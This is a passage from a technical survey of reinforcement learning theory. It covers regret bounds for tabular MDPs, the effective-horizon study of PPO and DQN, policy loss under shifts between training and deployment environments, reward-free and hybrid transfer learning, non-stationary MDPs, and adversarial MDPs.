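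The same algorithm has a smaller regret bound when the best policy earns little. Its expected regret is at most of order √(SAH²K·v∗) · log⁵(SAHK), where v∗ is the optimal value. For the six-step river, the square root is about 1.9√K, compared with 51√K for the minimax rate. But the logarithmic factor is about 1.9 million after a million episodes, so the bound is still of no practical use.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine gaps and variance in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*. They prove that MVP's regret from each suboptimal action is at most of order H²/Δ, and less if the variance is small. They also show that the variance has to be measured separately for each state, even for states the learner rarely visits. Such a state has little effect on a √K bound, but over a long enough run the learner still has to test the actions there, and this takes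 many visits if the outcomes are very random.

*Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) extended this approach to a model-free learner. In deterministic tasks, its regret bound is of order H^(16/3)·SA/Δ_min^(1/3), up to logarithms. Making the smallest gap, Δ_min, a thousand times smaller multiplies the bound by only ten. The bound grows much faster with the horizon H, and H^(16/3) is about 8.7 million for 20-step episodes.

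*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, by Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), gives variance-dependent upper and lower bounds that match only for learners that already know the transition probabilities, which are the hardest part of the river task to learn.

### Deep reinforcement learning on 155 environments

Practical systems usually replace the table of values with a neural network and explore largely at random. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether theoretical bounds could predict when such systems succeed. They built complete tables for 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games and 33 from MiniGrid grid worlds. The environments ranged from tens of states to tens of millions, and episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps.

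Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. They then compared the number of steps each algorithm needed with five bounds. The median ratio in the table is the typical factor by which a bound overestimated or underestimated that number when the algorithm succeeded.

| Bound based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Median ratio, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median ratio, DQN |
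|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible action sequence | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 | 55 billion |
| Time for random play to try every pair | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Number of steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH steps | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

The bound for optimistic exploration was about the right size but a poor guide to which environments were hard. It depends only on S, A and H, whereas the difficulty for PPO and DQN also depends on where the rewards are. Using the bound with the best cut-off to predict whether PPO would succeed gave the right answer in 67% of environments, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

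Laidlaw and colleagues found a better predictor, which is whether a learner would act optimally if it estimated the value of each action followed by random play and then always chose the highest-valued action. This was true in about two thirds of the environments, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved.

At each step of the episode, the algorithm GORP ("Greedy Over Random Policy") tries every sequence of k actions m times, acting randomly afterwards, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. The effective horizon is k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m, where A is the number of actions. GORP needs H²·A^(effective horizon) steps, where H is the length of the episode. If only one sequence of actions gives any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action adds to the reward, the effective horizon hardly depends on the episode's length, even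 if the whole reward arrives at the end.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The effective horizon correctly predicted PPO's success in 86% of environments. It is less useful in advance because calculating it requires the full table of the environment. The study also covered only deterministic tasks, where a learner can memorise a sequence of actions without generalising between states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) later extended the idea to environments with random transitions.

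### Images and text

A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states. A 100-word passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰. Even a bound with no burn-in, √(SAH³K), falls below the largest possible loss only after SAH episodes. For the image, with two actions and ten-step episodes, that is about 2.5 × 10³¹ episodes, which would take about 800 trillion years at a billion episodes per second.

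A better algorithm for arbitrary MDPs cannot improve the worst-case dependence on the number of states, S, because the lower bound has the same dependence. That bound comes from environments where testing an action in one state reveals nothing about any other state.

Learning from images or text is possible only if experience in one state is informative about others. Theorists therefore add assumptions about structure. In a linear MDP, for example, a list of d known features describes each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Bounds can then depend on d instead of S. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that some linear MDPs force an expected regret of order

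dH³·log K / Δ_min,

and that an existing optimistic algorithm comes within a factor of d of this, up to logarithms. With 100 features, the number of possible images no longer matters, but the guarantee now depends on whether the features really do describe the environment.

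## Where do the proofs need the environment to stay the same?

Every guarantee so far compares a learner with the best policy for the MDP that produced its data. In practice, a learner often trains in one environment, such as a simulator (the training environment), and then works in another (the deployment environment). A policy is frozen if it no longer changes once deployed. The theorems do not cover a frozen policy in a different MDP, because their proofs rely on a single fixed MDP at four points.

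### Four uses of a fixed MDP

The learner's estimates approach the transition probabilities that produced its data, and Azar and colleagues define regret under those same probabilities. Suppose a right stroke succeeds with probability 0.35 in the training river and 0.20 in the deployment river. After a million right strokes in training, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within 0.0014 of 0.35, with 95% confidence. That estimate is about 0.15 too high for the deployment river, and further training tightens the bound around 0.35 without reducing this error.

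The proofs also need the learner's values V̄ to be optimistic, but V̄ is optimistic only for the training environment. Suppose a weir blocks the middle of the river during training. A swimmer in the first state can then earn at most 0.0030 in a six-step episode, by going left, and V̄ approaches this value as data accumulate. If the weir is removed after training, the best policy earns 0.0080. V̄ is now below the best policy's value, so the difference between V̄ and the learner's policy's value no longer bounds the regret.

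In the training environment, mistakes produce data that make further mistakes less likely. R-MAX can try unknown state-action pairs at most SA·m times in total, and UCBVI's bonus for a pair shrinks with every visit. A frozen policy doesn't learn from its mistakes, so it can lose the same amount in every episode. Even if R-MAX kept running, it would miss a change in a pair it had already tried m times, because it never revises that pair's estimates.

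Finally, a learner with low regret collects little data on actions that are poor in training. If its expected regret is R, it takes an action with gap Δ at most R/Δ times on average, or 500 times if R = 500 and Δ = 1. Avoiding a poor action earns more reward while the action stays poor, but that action may be the best one in deployment. Chen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in learning from a fixed set of past data, which may cover only part of the environment and come from policies unlike the one the learner needs.

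### One training run, two possible deployments

A simple example shows that no amount of training is enough on its own. Take an environment with one state and two actions, a and b, and episodes of H steps. After training, the learner enters one of two deployment environments:

- In environment A, action a pays 1 at every step and b pays nothing.
- In environment B, action b pays 1 at every step and a pays nothing.

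The best policy earns H in either one. Let qₕ be the probability that the frozen policy chooses a at step h. It earns q₁ + … + q_H in A, and H minus that sum in B. Its two losses therefore satisfy

loss in A + loss in B = H,

so at least one of them is H/2 or more.

The learner cannot tell from training which action to prefer, because the training data have the same distribution whichever environment comes next. This holds for every algorithm and any amount of data, even if the learner knows the training environment exactly. If training involves chance, the learner's average losses in the two possible deployment environments still add up to H. With H = 100, the learner loses an average of at least 50 per episode in at least one of them, or 500,000 over 10,000 episodes.

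A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step loses exactly H/2 in both environments, so the bound can't be improved. A well-trained policy can do much worse. If it was trained in A and is within ε of optimal there, it loses at least H − ε in B.

The same argument works if only the transition probabilities change. Suppose one action leads from the starting state to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a state that gives none. If the actions swap destinations between A and B, the losses add up to H − 1, because the first step gives no reward in either case.

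The example relies on a policy that doesn't react to what happens in deployment. A learner that remembered its first reward could switch actions after one step, but it would then be learning in the new environment. Other ways to avoid the problem are to train in several environments, to plan for the worst environment in a set, or to assume that the deployment environment is close to the training environment.

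### How much a small shift can cost

Suppose that rewards stay the same and lie between 0 and 1. Let P and P′ be the transition probabilities in training and deployment, and suppose that for every state and action the two rows of probabilities differ by at most p in L1 distance. Take any policy, and let Vₕ and V′ₕ be its values at step h in the two environments. The rewards cancel, so

Vₕ − V′ₕ = PVₕ₊₁ − P′V′ₕ₊₁ = P′(Vₕ₊₁ − V′ₕ₊₁) + (P − P′)Vₕ₊₁.

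The term P′(Vₕ₊₁ − V′ₕ₊₁) is an average of the same difference one step later. To bound (P − P′)Vₕ₊₁, note that Vₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H − h. Subtracting (H − h)/2 from every value leaves the term unchanged, because the entries of P − P′ sum to zero. No value then exceeds (H − h)/2 in size, so the term is at most p(H − h)/2. Adding these terms over the episode gives

|V₁ − V′₁| ≤ (p/2) · [(H−1) + (H−2) + … + 1] = H(H−1)p/4.

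This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) traces to Kearns and Singh. The bound grows with H² because a shift can act at each of H steps and affect all later rewards. R-MAX's proof uses a similar calculation to bound the effect of estimation errors. Gathering more data shrinks those errors but does not reduce p.

With H = 100 and p = 0.01, a policy's value can change by up to about 25, out of a maximum of 100. The trained policy may lose that much while the best policy for deployment gains as much. A policy within ε of optimal in training is therefore within

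ε + H(H−1)p/2

of optimal in deployment, which is ε + 49.5 here.

Actual losses can come fairly close to this. Suppose that at the start of a 100-step episode the learner switches on one of two machines, which pays 1 per step until it breaks. In training, each machine breaks with probability 0.005 per step, so either choice is optimal and earns 78.8 on average. In deployment, the first machine breaks with probability 0.01 per step and the second never breaks. Each row has shifted by only 0.01, but a policy that picks the first machine now earns 63.4 on average, while the best policy earns 100.

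The simulation lemma does give a guarantee when the environment shifts, but only for very small shifts. It guarantees that the shift causes a loss of at most 1 in a 100-step episode only if p is below about 0.0002. Longer training reduces ε but not the part of the bound that depends on p. The bound on a frozen policy's total regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of deployment episodes, not to its square root.

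The lemma's bound also has to cover the worst-case shift of a given size. In the six-step river with p = 0.01, the bound on the change in value is 0.075, more than nine times what the best policy earns. If right strokes succeed with probability 0.345 instead of 0.35, and leave the swimmer in place more often, that policy loses only about 0.0004. But if every stroke carries the swimmer straight to the last state with probability 0.005, the policy gains about 0.07.

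Jiang gives a finer version that distinguishes these cases. For each state–action pair, it multiplies the policy's expected number of visits by the change in the average value of the next state, then adds up the results. A change in a pair that the policy never reaches doesn't affect that policy's value, although it may make another policy better.

The old policy can stay optimal after the environment changes. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, study pairs of discounted tasks whose transition rows and rewards differ by at most β. They prove that the optimal values Q∗ of the two tasks then differ by at most β/(1−γ)². If the best action in every state has a Q∗ value that exceeds the others by more than twice that bound, it remains the best. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.01, this margin must be more than 8, while no value can exceed 20.

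### When only the reward changes

In the two-environment example, the learner had to choose its policy before it knew the new rewards. If it learns the new rewards first, and the transition probabilities haven't changed, it can plan again using its existing transition estimates. Chen and colleagues consider this reuse an advantage of model-based learning. An ordinary low-regret learner may still lack the necessary data, because it rarely visited the parts of the environment that looked poor under the old rewards.

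*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to collect data that can be used for any later reward function. The learner first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a series of reward functions and must compute a policy within ε of optimal for each, without collecting more data.

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the learner sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It runs an ordinary exploration algorithm on this task and keeps the resulting policies.
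2. It changes these policies so that they choose an action at random on reaching their target.
3. It plays policies drawn at random from the whole collection, and estimates the transition probabilities from the data.
4. When a real reward arrives, it plans in the estimated MDP.

Some states are too hard to reach often enough. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability at least ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and the reward that follows a visit to one totals at most H, so ignoring them loses at most ε/2 in expected reward. In a river of 20 states with 20-step episodes, the swimmer reaches the last state within an episode with probability about 2.5 in a billion. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 6 in a million, so the learner can ignore that state as long as the reward there is at most 1.

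When ε is small, the method needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, regardless of how many reward functions it is later given and even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the data. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reduces the number of episodes to S²AH³/ε² for small ε and proves a matching lower bound for time-inhomogeneous tasks.

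Learning for a single reward takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, and preparing for every reward takes about S times as many. With a single reward, the learner only needs accurate averages of one optimal value function. Different rewards have different value functions, so the learner has to estimate whole rows of transition probabilities, as UCRL2 does.

If there are only M possible rewards and the learner knows them in advance, it needs far less data. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for all of them within about

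SAH³·log M/ε² episodes,

up to other logarithms and with no burn-in. In each episode the learner draws one of the rewards at random and follows an optimistic policy for it, while a single set of transition estimates serves them all. From time to time it replays its policies to get fresh data and computes a cautious value for each reward. Rewards with a large gap between the optimistic and cautious values then become more likely in later draws, so the learner concentrates on those it understands least.

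Chen and Zhang prove a lower bound of order SAH³·min{log M, S}/ε². With 1,000 states and 1,000 rewards, learning each reward separately takes 1,000 times as many samples as learning one, while learning them together takes about 7 times as many. In the river, S is 6, so reward-free exploration needs fewer samples once there are more than about 400 rewards, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

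All these guarantees still depend on fixed transition probabilities. If those change, the learner has an accurate model of the wrong environment.

### Learning with an imperfect simulator

A nearly accurate simulator may reduce the amount of real data a learner needs, depending on where its errors are and what the learner knows about them.

Jiang shows that a single error in an unknown place can make a simulator useless. In one example, a row of obstacles with one gate separates an agent from its reward, and an episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle. The simulator is correct everywhere except at the gate, which it shows as another obstacle. The agent still has to try the obstacles one by one, so the number of real episodes grows with the number of states. A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place is no better, because after one failed attempt the agent corrects that error and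 is left with a simulator that shows no gate.

The simulator does help if it stays optimistic: however many of its errors the learner corrects, the best policy in the simulator must look at least as good as the best real policy. Jiang gives an algorithm for this case:

1. Find the best policy in the simulator and run it in the real environment.
2. If it earns nearly as much as the simulator predicted, return it.
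3. Otherwise, keep running it and recording transitions until some state–action pair has enough data. Replace that pair's row in the simulator with the observed frequencies, and start again.

A policy that fails the test in step 2 earns at least 3ε/5 less than predicted. Simulator errors of at most ε/(10H²) in total variation distance (half the L1 distance) can account for at most ε/2 of that shortfall. The policy must therefore visit pairs with larger, uncorrected errors at least ε/10 times per episode on average. These visits produce the data to correct the errors, just as mistakes produce useful data in the proof for R-MAX. The number of episodes depends on how many pairs have these larger errors, but not on S or A.

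The learner has to use the simulator to decide where to collect real data. Jiang proves that no algorithm can achieve a similar bound if it collects all its data without consulting the simulator, even when the simulator is optimistic.

Feng and colleagues consider an approximate model that may be wrong everywhere, but only by a small amount. The learner can sample any state and action in the true environment. Since Q∗ differs by at most β/(1−γ)² between the model and the true environment, an action that trails the best one by more than 2β/(1−γ)² in the model can't be optimal in the true environment. The learner discards these actions and samples only the rest. If N actions remain across all states, the number of samples needed falls from SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) to N/(ε²(1−γ)³), up to logarithmic factors.

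If all actions are equally good in the approximate model, the learner can't discard any, and Feng and colleagues prove that for small ε the model then reduces the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. They also tested Q-learning on a sailing task, starting from the optimal values of a model at a distance of 0.3. The learner did better at first, but needed as many samples to reach high rewards as one that started without the model.

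*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for a learner that has old data from one environment and explores another. For any ε up to 1/48, if the two environments' transition rows may differ by 48ε/H² or more in total variation, the learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² new steps in the worst case, the same as if it started from scratch. With H = 100 and ε = 0.02, the limit applies if the rows may differ by 0.0001.

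This fits with the simulation lemma. If the total variation distance is at most α, the best policy for the old environment is within about H²α of optimal in the new one, so old data alone can give that accuracy. Getting the error below about H²α/48 takes the same order of new steps with or without the old data.

Qu and colleagues get a better result by assuming that each row either stays the same or changes by at least a known amount β, now measured in total variation, and that the learner can reach every state-action pair with probability at least σ. Their algorithm first explores until it can tell which rows have changed, then reuses the old data for the others. In a grid of 16 states, where the new environment had three traps that the old one lacked, it found an optimal policy within about a million steps and learned faster than an algorithm without the old data.

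| Result | What the learner can assume | New data needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang | X pairs with large errors, simulator always optimistic, total reward at most 1 | X²H⁴/ε³ episodes |
| Feng and colleagues | every row and reward within β, leaving N candidate actions | N/(ε²(1−γ)³) samples |
| Qu and colleagues, worst case | every row within α, with α at least 48ε/H² | H³SA/ε² steps |
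| Qu and colleagues, clear shifts | B changed rows, each by at least β, every pair reachable | H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)² steps |

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, drop the requirement that changes be either zero or large. Their learner knows only a limit ν on the L1 shift of each row. It computes one optimistic value from the new data alone and another from the old and new data together, and uses the smaller. If it has n₀ old tries of a pair and n new ones, the bonus for the combined data includes an extra term,

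Hν · n₀/(n₀ + n),

which covers the possible bias in the old data.

This example uses H = 20, ν = 0.01 and 10,000 old tries, and simplifies the rest of the bonus to H divided by the square root of the number of tries. After 100 new tries, the bonus is 2.0 for the new data alone and 0.40 for the combined data, so the old data help a lot. After 10,000 new tries, the bonuses are 0.20 and 0.24, so the learner is better off without the old data.

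This safeguard keeps old data from making the guarantee much worse. According to *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), an earlier regret bound for finite MDPs grew in proportion to the shift even when the old data were useless. The newer bound avoids this and also covers tasks whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known models.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, on some pairs of environments, a learner with unlimited old data still has an error of order H²ν until it has enough new data to learn without the old data. The simulation lemma's dependence on H² is therefore unavoidable in general.

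Wu and colleagues argue that the learner must know some limit on the shift. They cite earlier work on bandits, which are MDPs with one-step episodes. Without such a limit, no bandit algorithm can guarantee better results from biased old data than from new data alone. But they do give a version that tries different guesses for the size of the bias. When the old data are misleading, its regret bound is H√(SA) times the optimal rate for learning from scratch, a factor of about 69 for the river with H = 20.

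## What if the environment changes while the learner keeps learning?

Unlike a frozen policy, a learner that keeps learning can recover after a change. Jaksch and colleagues proved a regret bound for this case in the paper that introduced UCRL2. They let the MDP change up to ℓ−1 times in T steps, which splits the run into ℓ periods, and assumed that the diameter never exceeds D. They measured regret against the best policy of each period:

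Σ (ρ∗(t) − rₜ), summed over steps t = 1, …, T,

where ρ∗(t) is the best average reward in the MDP that applies at step t. Later papers call this **dynamic regret**. The learner restarts UCRL2 on a fixed schedule, without trying to detect changes. With probability at least 1−δ, its dynamic regret is at most

65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · DS√(A · log(T/δ)).

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Suppose the learner restarts every τ steps. A block between two restarts can go wrong in two ways:

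- If the MDP changes during the block, the learner mixes old and new data and may lose everything, up to τ. Fewer than ℓ blocks contain a change, so this costs at most ℓτ.
- If the MDP stays the same, the learner pays UCRL2's usual regret of about DS√(Aτ) for starting from scratch. Over T/τ blocks, this costs DS√A · T/√τ.

Restarting less often increases the first regret term and decreases the second. Ignoring the factor DS√A, the two terms are equal when the learner restarts every τ = (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps, and each is then ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In a run of a billion steps with seven changes (ℓ = 8), the learner restarts every 250,000 steps, or 4,000 times.

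If T is unknown, the learner restarts at step i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The blocks then lengthen at about the right rate, but the learner still has to know ℓ.

Each restart throws away all the data, including data on state-action pairs that never change. If the current changes only in the third state of the river, the swimmer still has to relearn all 12 pairs, thousands of times, even though the river changed only once. With one change and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 280 trillion steps, compared with 470 million for UCRL2 in an unchanging river.

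### Variation budgets

Counting changes works badly when the environment drifts. If the chance of a successful right stroke falls from 0.35 to 0.20 in a thousand small steps, ℓ is 1,001, although the river has changed no more than if the fall had been sudden. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, therefore measure the total amount of change with two variation budgets:

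B_r = Σ max |rₜ₊₁(s,a) − rₜ(s,a)| and B_p = Σ max ‖Pₜ₊₁(·|s,a) − Pₜ(·|s,a)‖₁.

Each sum is over time, and each maximum is over state-action pairs. In the example, B_p is 0.30 whether the fall is sudden or gradual, provided the chance of staying put rises by the same amount.

A natural way to handle drift with total budget Δ is a **sliding window**, in which the learner uses only its last W steps of data. Estimation errors then add about T/√W to the regret, and using data up to W steps old adds about ΔW. This is the same trade-off as before, with Δ in place of ℓ, so the best window gives a regret of order Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

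For episodic tasks, this is close to the best possible rate. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, proved a lower bound of

Ω( (H⁴SAΔ)^(1/3) · K^(2/3) ),

rewritten here in terms of the number of episodes, K. Their algorithm RestartQ-UCB, a version of optimistic Q-learning with scheduled restarts, comes within a factor of H^(1/3) of this. Like restarted UCRL2, it forgets everything at each restart, a weakness that *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out to address.

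### Why a window can mislead an optimistic learner

In tasks that never restart, a plain sliding window can fail. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states. In each state, one action moves the learner to the other state and one keeps it where it is, so the diameter is always 1. From time to time, the two actions swap effects.

Suppose this happens every 1,000 steps, and the window covers 4,000 steps. The learner also switches policies now and then, and by bad luck it nearly always uses whichever action currently stays put. Its window may then contain only two crossings, one in each direction. For each state, the learner estimates that one action crosses about once in a thousand tries and the other never does. The estimated MDP has a diameter of about 1,000, although no MDP the learner faced had a diameter above 1. UCRL2's proof requires the true MDP to be in the plausible set,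 because that keeps the optimistic values within D of each other. Here the data come from a mixture of MDPs, and the mixture may have a far larger diameter than any of its parts.

Cheung and colleagues solve this by **confidence widening**, which adds a constant η to the L1 radius around each row of estimated probabilities. With η = 0.1, the widened set includes MDPs in which an action's probability of crossing is 0.05 higher than estimated, which brings the diameter down to about 20. If the widened set still excludes the current MDP, the transition probabilities must have moved by more than η within the window, and the variation budget limits how often that can happen.

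Widening has a cost, because extra optimism of η per step adds about DηT to the regret. The best choice of W and η gives

Õ( D · (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4) ).

Over 100 million steps, T^(3/4) is a million, compared with about 215,000 for T^(2/3). The learner has to know the budgets to choose W and η, but a second algorithm, BORL, achieves the same rate without them. It divides the run into blocks, tries different settings in different blocks, and uses a bandit algorithm to favour the settings that earn the most reward.

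### Restarting only after a change

A learner that knew when the MDP changed could restart only then. Each of its ℓ periods would last T/ℓ steps on average and cost about √(T/ℓ), for a total of

ℓ · √(T/ℓ) = √(ℓT).

With a billion steps and seven changes, √(ℓT) is about 89,000, while the rate for scheduled restarts is two million, ignoring the factors of D, S and A in both. No learner can improve on √(ℓT) in general, because the environment might consist of ℓ unrelated hard problems, one after another.

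*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents an algorithm called MASTER that achieves this rate without needing ℓ or Δ as inputs. MASTER can be wrapped around almost any optimistic learner and checks for two signs of change.

The first sign of a change is that the learner earns much less reward than its optimistic values predict. In a fixed environment this gap shrinks as data accumulate, so a large gap means something has got worse.

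An improvement in the environment is harder to notice than a deterioration. If someone removes a weir from the river, a swimmer who has given up on going upstream will see no difference. MASTER therefore starts new copies of the learner from time to time, which explore from scratch. If a copy earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic value so far, the environment must have changed, because in a fixed environment that value is an upper limit on what any policy can earn.

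The copies have different lengths, since a short test can reveal a large change but a small one takes longer to detect. In a block of 1,024 rounds, where a round is an episode, MASTER starts on average 32 copies that last one round and four that last 64 rounds. The shortest copy scheduled at any moment chooses the actions, and the others pause. If either sign appears, MASTER restarts from scratch. Its regret is of order

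min{ √(ℓK), Δ^(1/3)·K^(2/3) + √K },

leaving out S, A and H.

In endless tasks, MASTER must be given the largest diameter to reach the corresponding rate. Without it, MASTER must be given ℓ or Δ, or its regret bound has an additional term of order T^(3/4). Wei and Luo left open whether a learner could reach the rate without any of these three quantities.

| Method | Task | Must know | Dynamic regret, up to logarithms |
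|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with scheduled restarts | endless | ℓ | DS√A · ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Sliding window with widening | endless | B_r and B_p | D·(B_r+B_p+1)^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4) |
| BORL | endless | neither budget | the same |
| MASTER with a version of UCRL2 | endless | D | the smaller of DS√(AℓT) and DS^(2/3)·(AΔ)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + DS√(AT) |
| RestartQ-UCB | episodic | Δ | (H⁵SAΔ)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) |
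| MASTER with Q-learning | episodic | neither ℓ nor Δ | the smaller of √(H⁵SAℓK) and (H⁷SAΔ)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) + √(H⁵SAK) |

MASTER's tests are too cautious for runs of ordinary length. The first test requires an average shortfall of at least

18 · (log₂K + 1) · ln(K/δ) / √k

after k rounds, even for the best base learner that the theorem allows. Rewards per round are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the test cannot detect anything while this threshold is above 1. With δ = 0.05, that rules out every run shorter than about 117 million rounds. The threshold for the second test is three times as high. In the bandit simulations in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), a learner with a dedicated change detector did better than MASTER.

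Li and Hsieh (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, add a change detector to existing learners for a related problem in which each option is its own Markov chain. Compared with a learner that knows when to restart, their learner's extra loss grows only as the square root of the product of the number of stationary periods and the length of the run.

### When drift never slows down

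All these bounds become linear in T if the drift grows in proportion to T, and this is unavoidable. For example, an MDP could have one state and two actions, with a fair coin flip at every step deciding which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Any learner gets 0.5 per step on average, while the best sequence of actions gets 1, so dynamic regret is T/2. The rewards change on about half the steps, so B_r is also about T/2.

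Under slower drift, regret still grows linearly, but at a lower rate. If the coin is tossed only once every 1,000 steps, the learner still loses 0.5 on average at the first step after each toss, or at least 500 over a million steps. Mao and colleagues' lower bound is also linear in K if Δ = cK for a small constant c, because it becomes (H⁴SAc)^(1/3)·K.

### Rewards chosen by an opponent

In the coin example, a policy that always takes the same action also earns about T/2. The learner therefore has small regret compared with the best *fixed* policy chosen in hindsight. This weaker comparison makes learning possible even when an opponent picks new rewards for every episode, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

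The basic method, Hedge, keeps a probability for each action in each state. After every episode, the learner multiplies each probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the action's value under that episode's rewards, and rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. With η = 0.1, if one action is worth 5 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.65. The policy changes gradually and stays random, so the opponent can't exploit a sudden switch.

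Hedge was designed for single decisions, but it also works in an MDP. For any comparison policy π∗, the loss in episode k is exactly

Σ q∗(s) · Σ (π∗(a|s) − πₖ(a|s)) · Qₖ(s,a),

where the outer sum is over states at each step, the inner sum is over actions, and q∗(s) is the chance that π∗ reaches s. Since the transition probabilities are fixed, q∗(s) is the same in every episode. The total regret is then a weighted sum of the regrets in the individual states, and Hedge keeps each of those to order √K.

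If the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees all the rewards after each episode, the optimal regret is of order H√K. If it has to learn the transition probabilities, *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the best rate so far. The leading term of its bound is √(H⁴SAK), where S is the number of states at each step. This is only a factor of √H larger than the minimax rate for fixed rewards, √(H³SAK). (The paper writes its own leading term as √(H³SAK) because it counts the same state at different steps as separate states.)

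UCBVI's proof relied on a single optimal value function V∗, but here the values change with every new set of rewards. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour instead use the profiles that Zhang and colleagues introduced to remove MVP's burn-in. They also apply the law of total variance to the learner's random choice of actions, which reduces part of the regret by a factor of √H.

If the learner sees only the rewards it receives and doesn't know the transition probabilities, the best known regret rate is H²S√(AK), according to *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026). That is √(HS) times the lower bound, or about 7.7 times for the river with ten-step episodes.

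These theorems assume that the opponent fixes the rewards in advance. An opponent who reacts to the learner's past behaviour can force linear regret in tasks that never restart, as Jaksch and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

### Transitions chosen by an opponent

If the opponent also controls the transition probabilities, q∗(s) can change in every episode, and the argument for Hedge fails. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) works out how much regret is then unavoidable. The amount depends on what the learner sees after each episode.

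| The learner sees | Regret against the best fixed policy |
|---|---|
| all rewards and all transition probabilities | √(H³SK·log A), which is optimal |
| all transition probabilities, but only its own rewards | between √(H³SAK) and √(H³S²AK·log A) |
| all rewards, but only its own transitions | at least √(A^(H−1)·SK) |
| only its own rewards and transitions | √(A^H·SK), which is optimal up to logarithms and powers of H |

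In the first case, the learner can run Hedge with each policy as an option. There are A^(HS) deterministic policies, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of that number. The difficulty is computational, since even the ten-step river has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, policies. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) proved regret bounds for an opponent who chooses both the rewards and the transition probabilities. An earlier bound for this setting grew with the amount of change in the transition probabilities, so it could be linear. According to Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even with full information. Like most such results, this rests on an unproved assumption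 about which problems are hard to compute.

When the learner sees only its own transitions, unlimited computing power doesn't help. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove a lower bound of

Ω( min{√(2^H·K), K} )

with a variant of the combination lock. In an ordinary lock, the learner can tell from the state whether it is still on the right path, so it can find the rewarding sequence one action at a time. Here the opponent relabels the states at random in every episode. The states then give nothing away, and the learner has to guess the whole sequence. With 50 steps and two actions, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences, and regret grows in proportion to K until the number of episodes is of that order.

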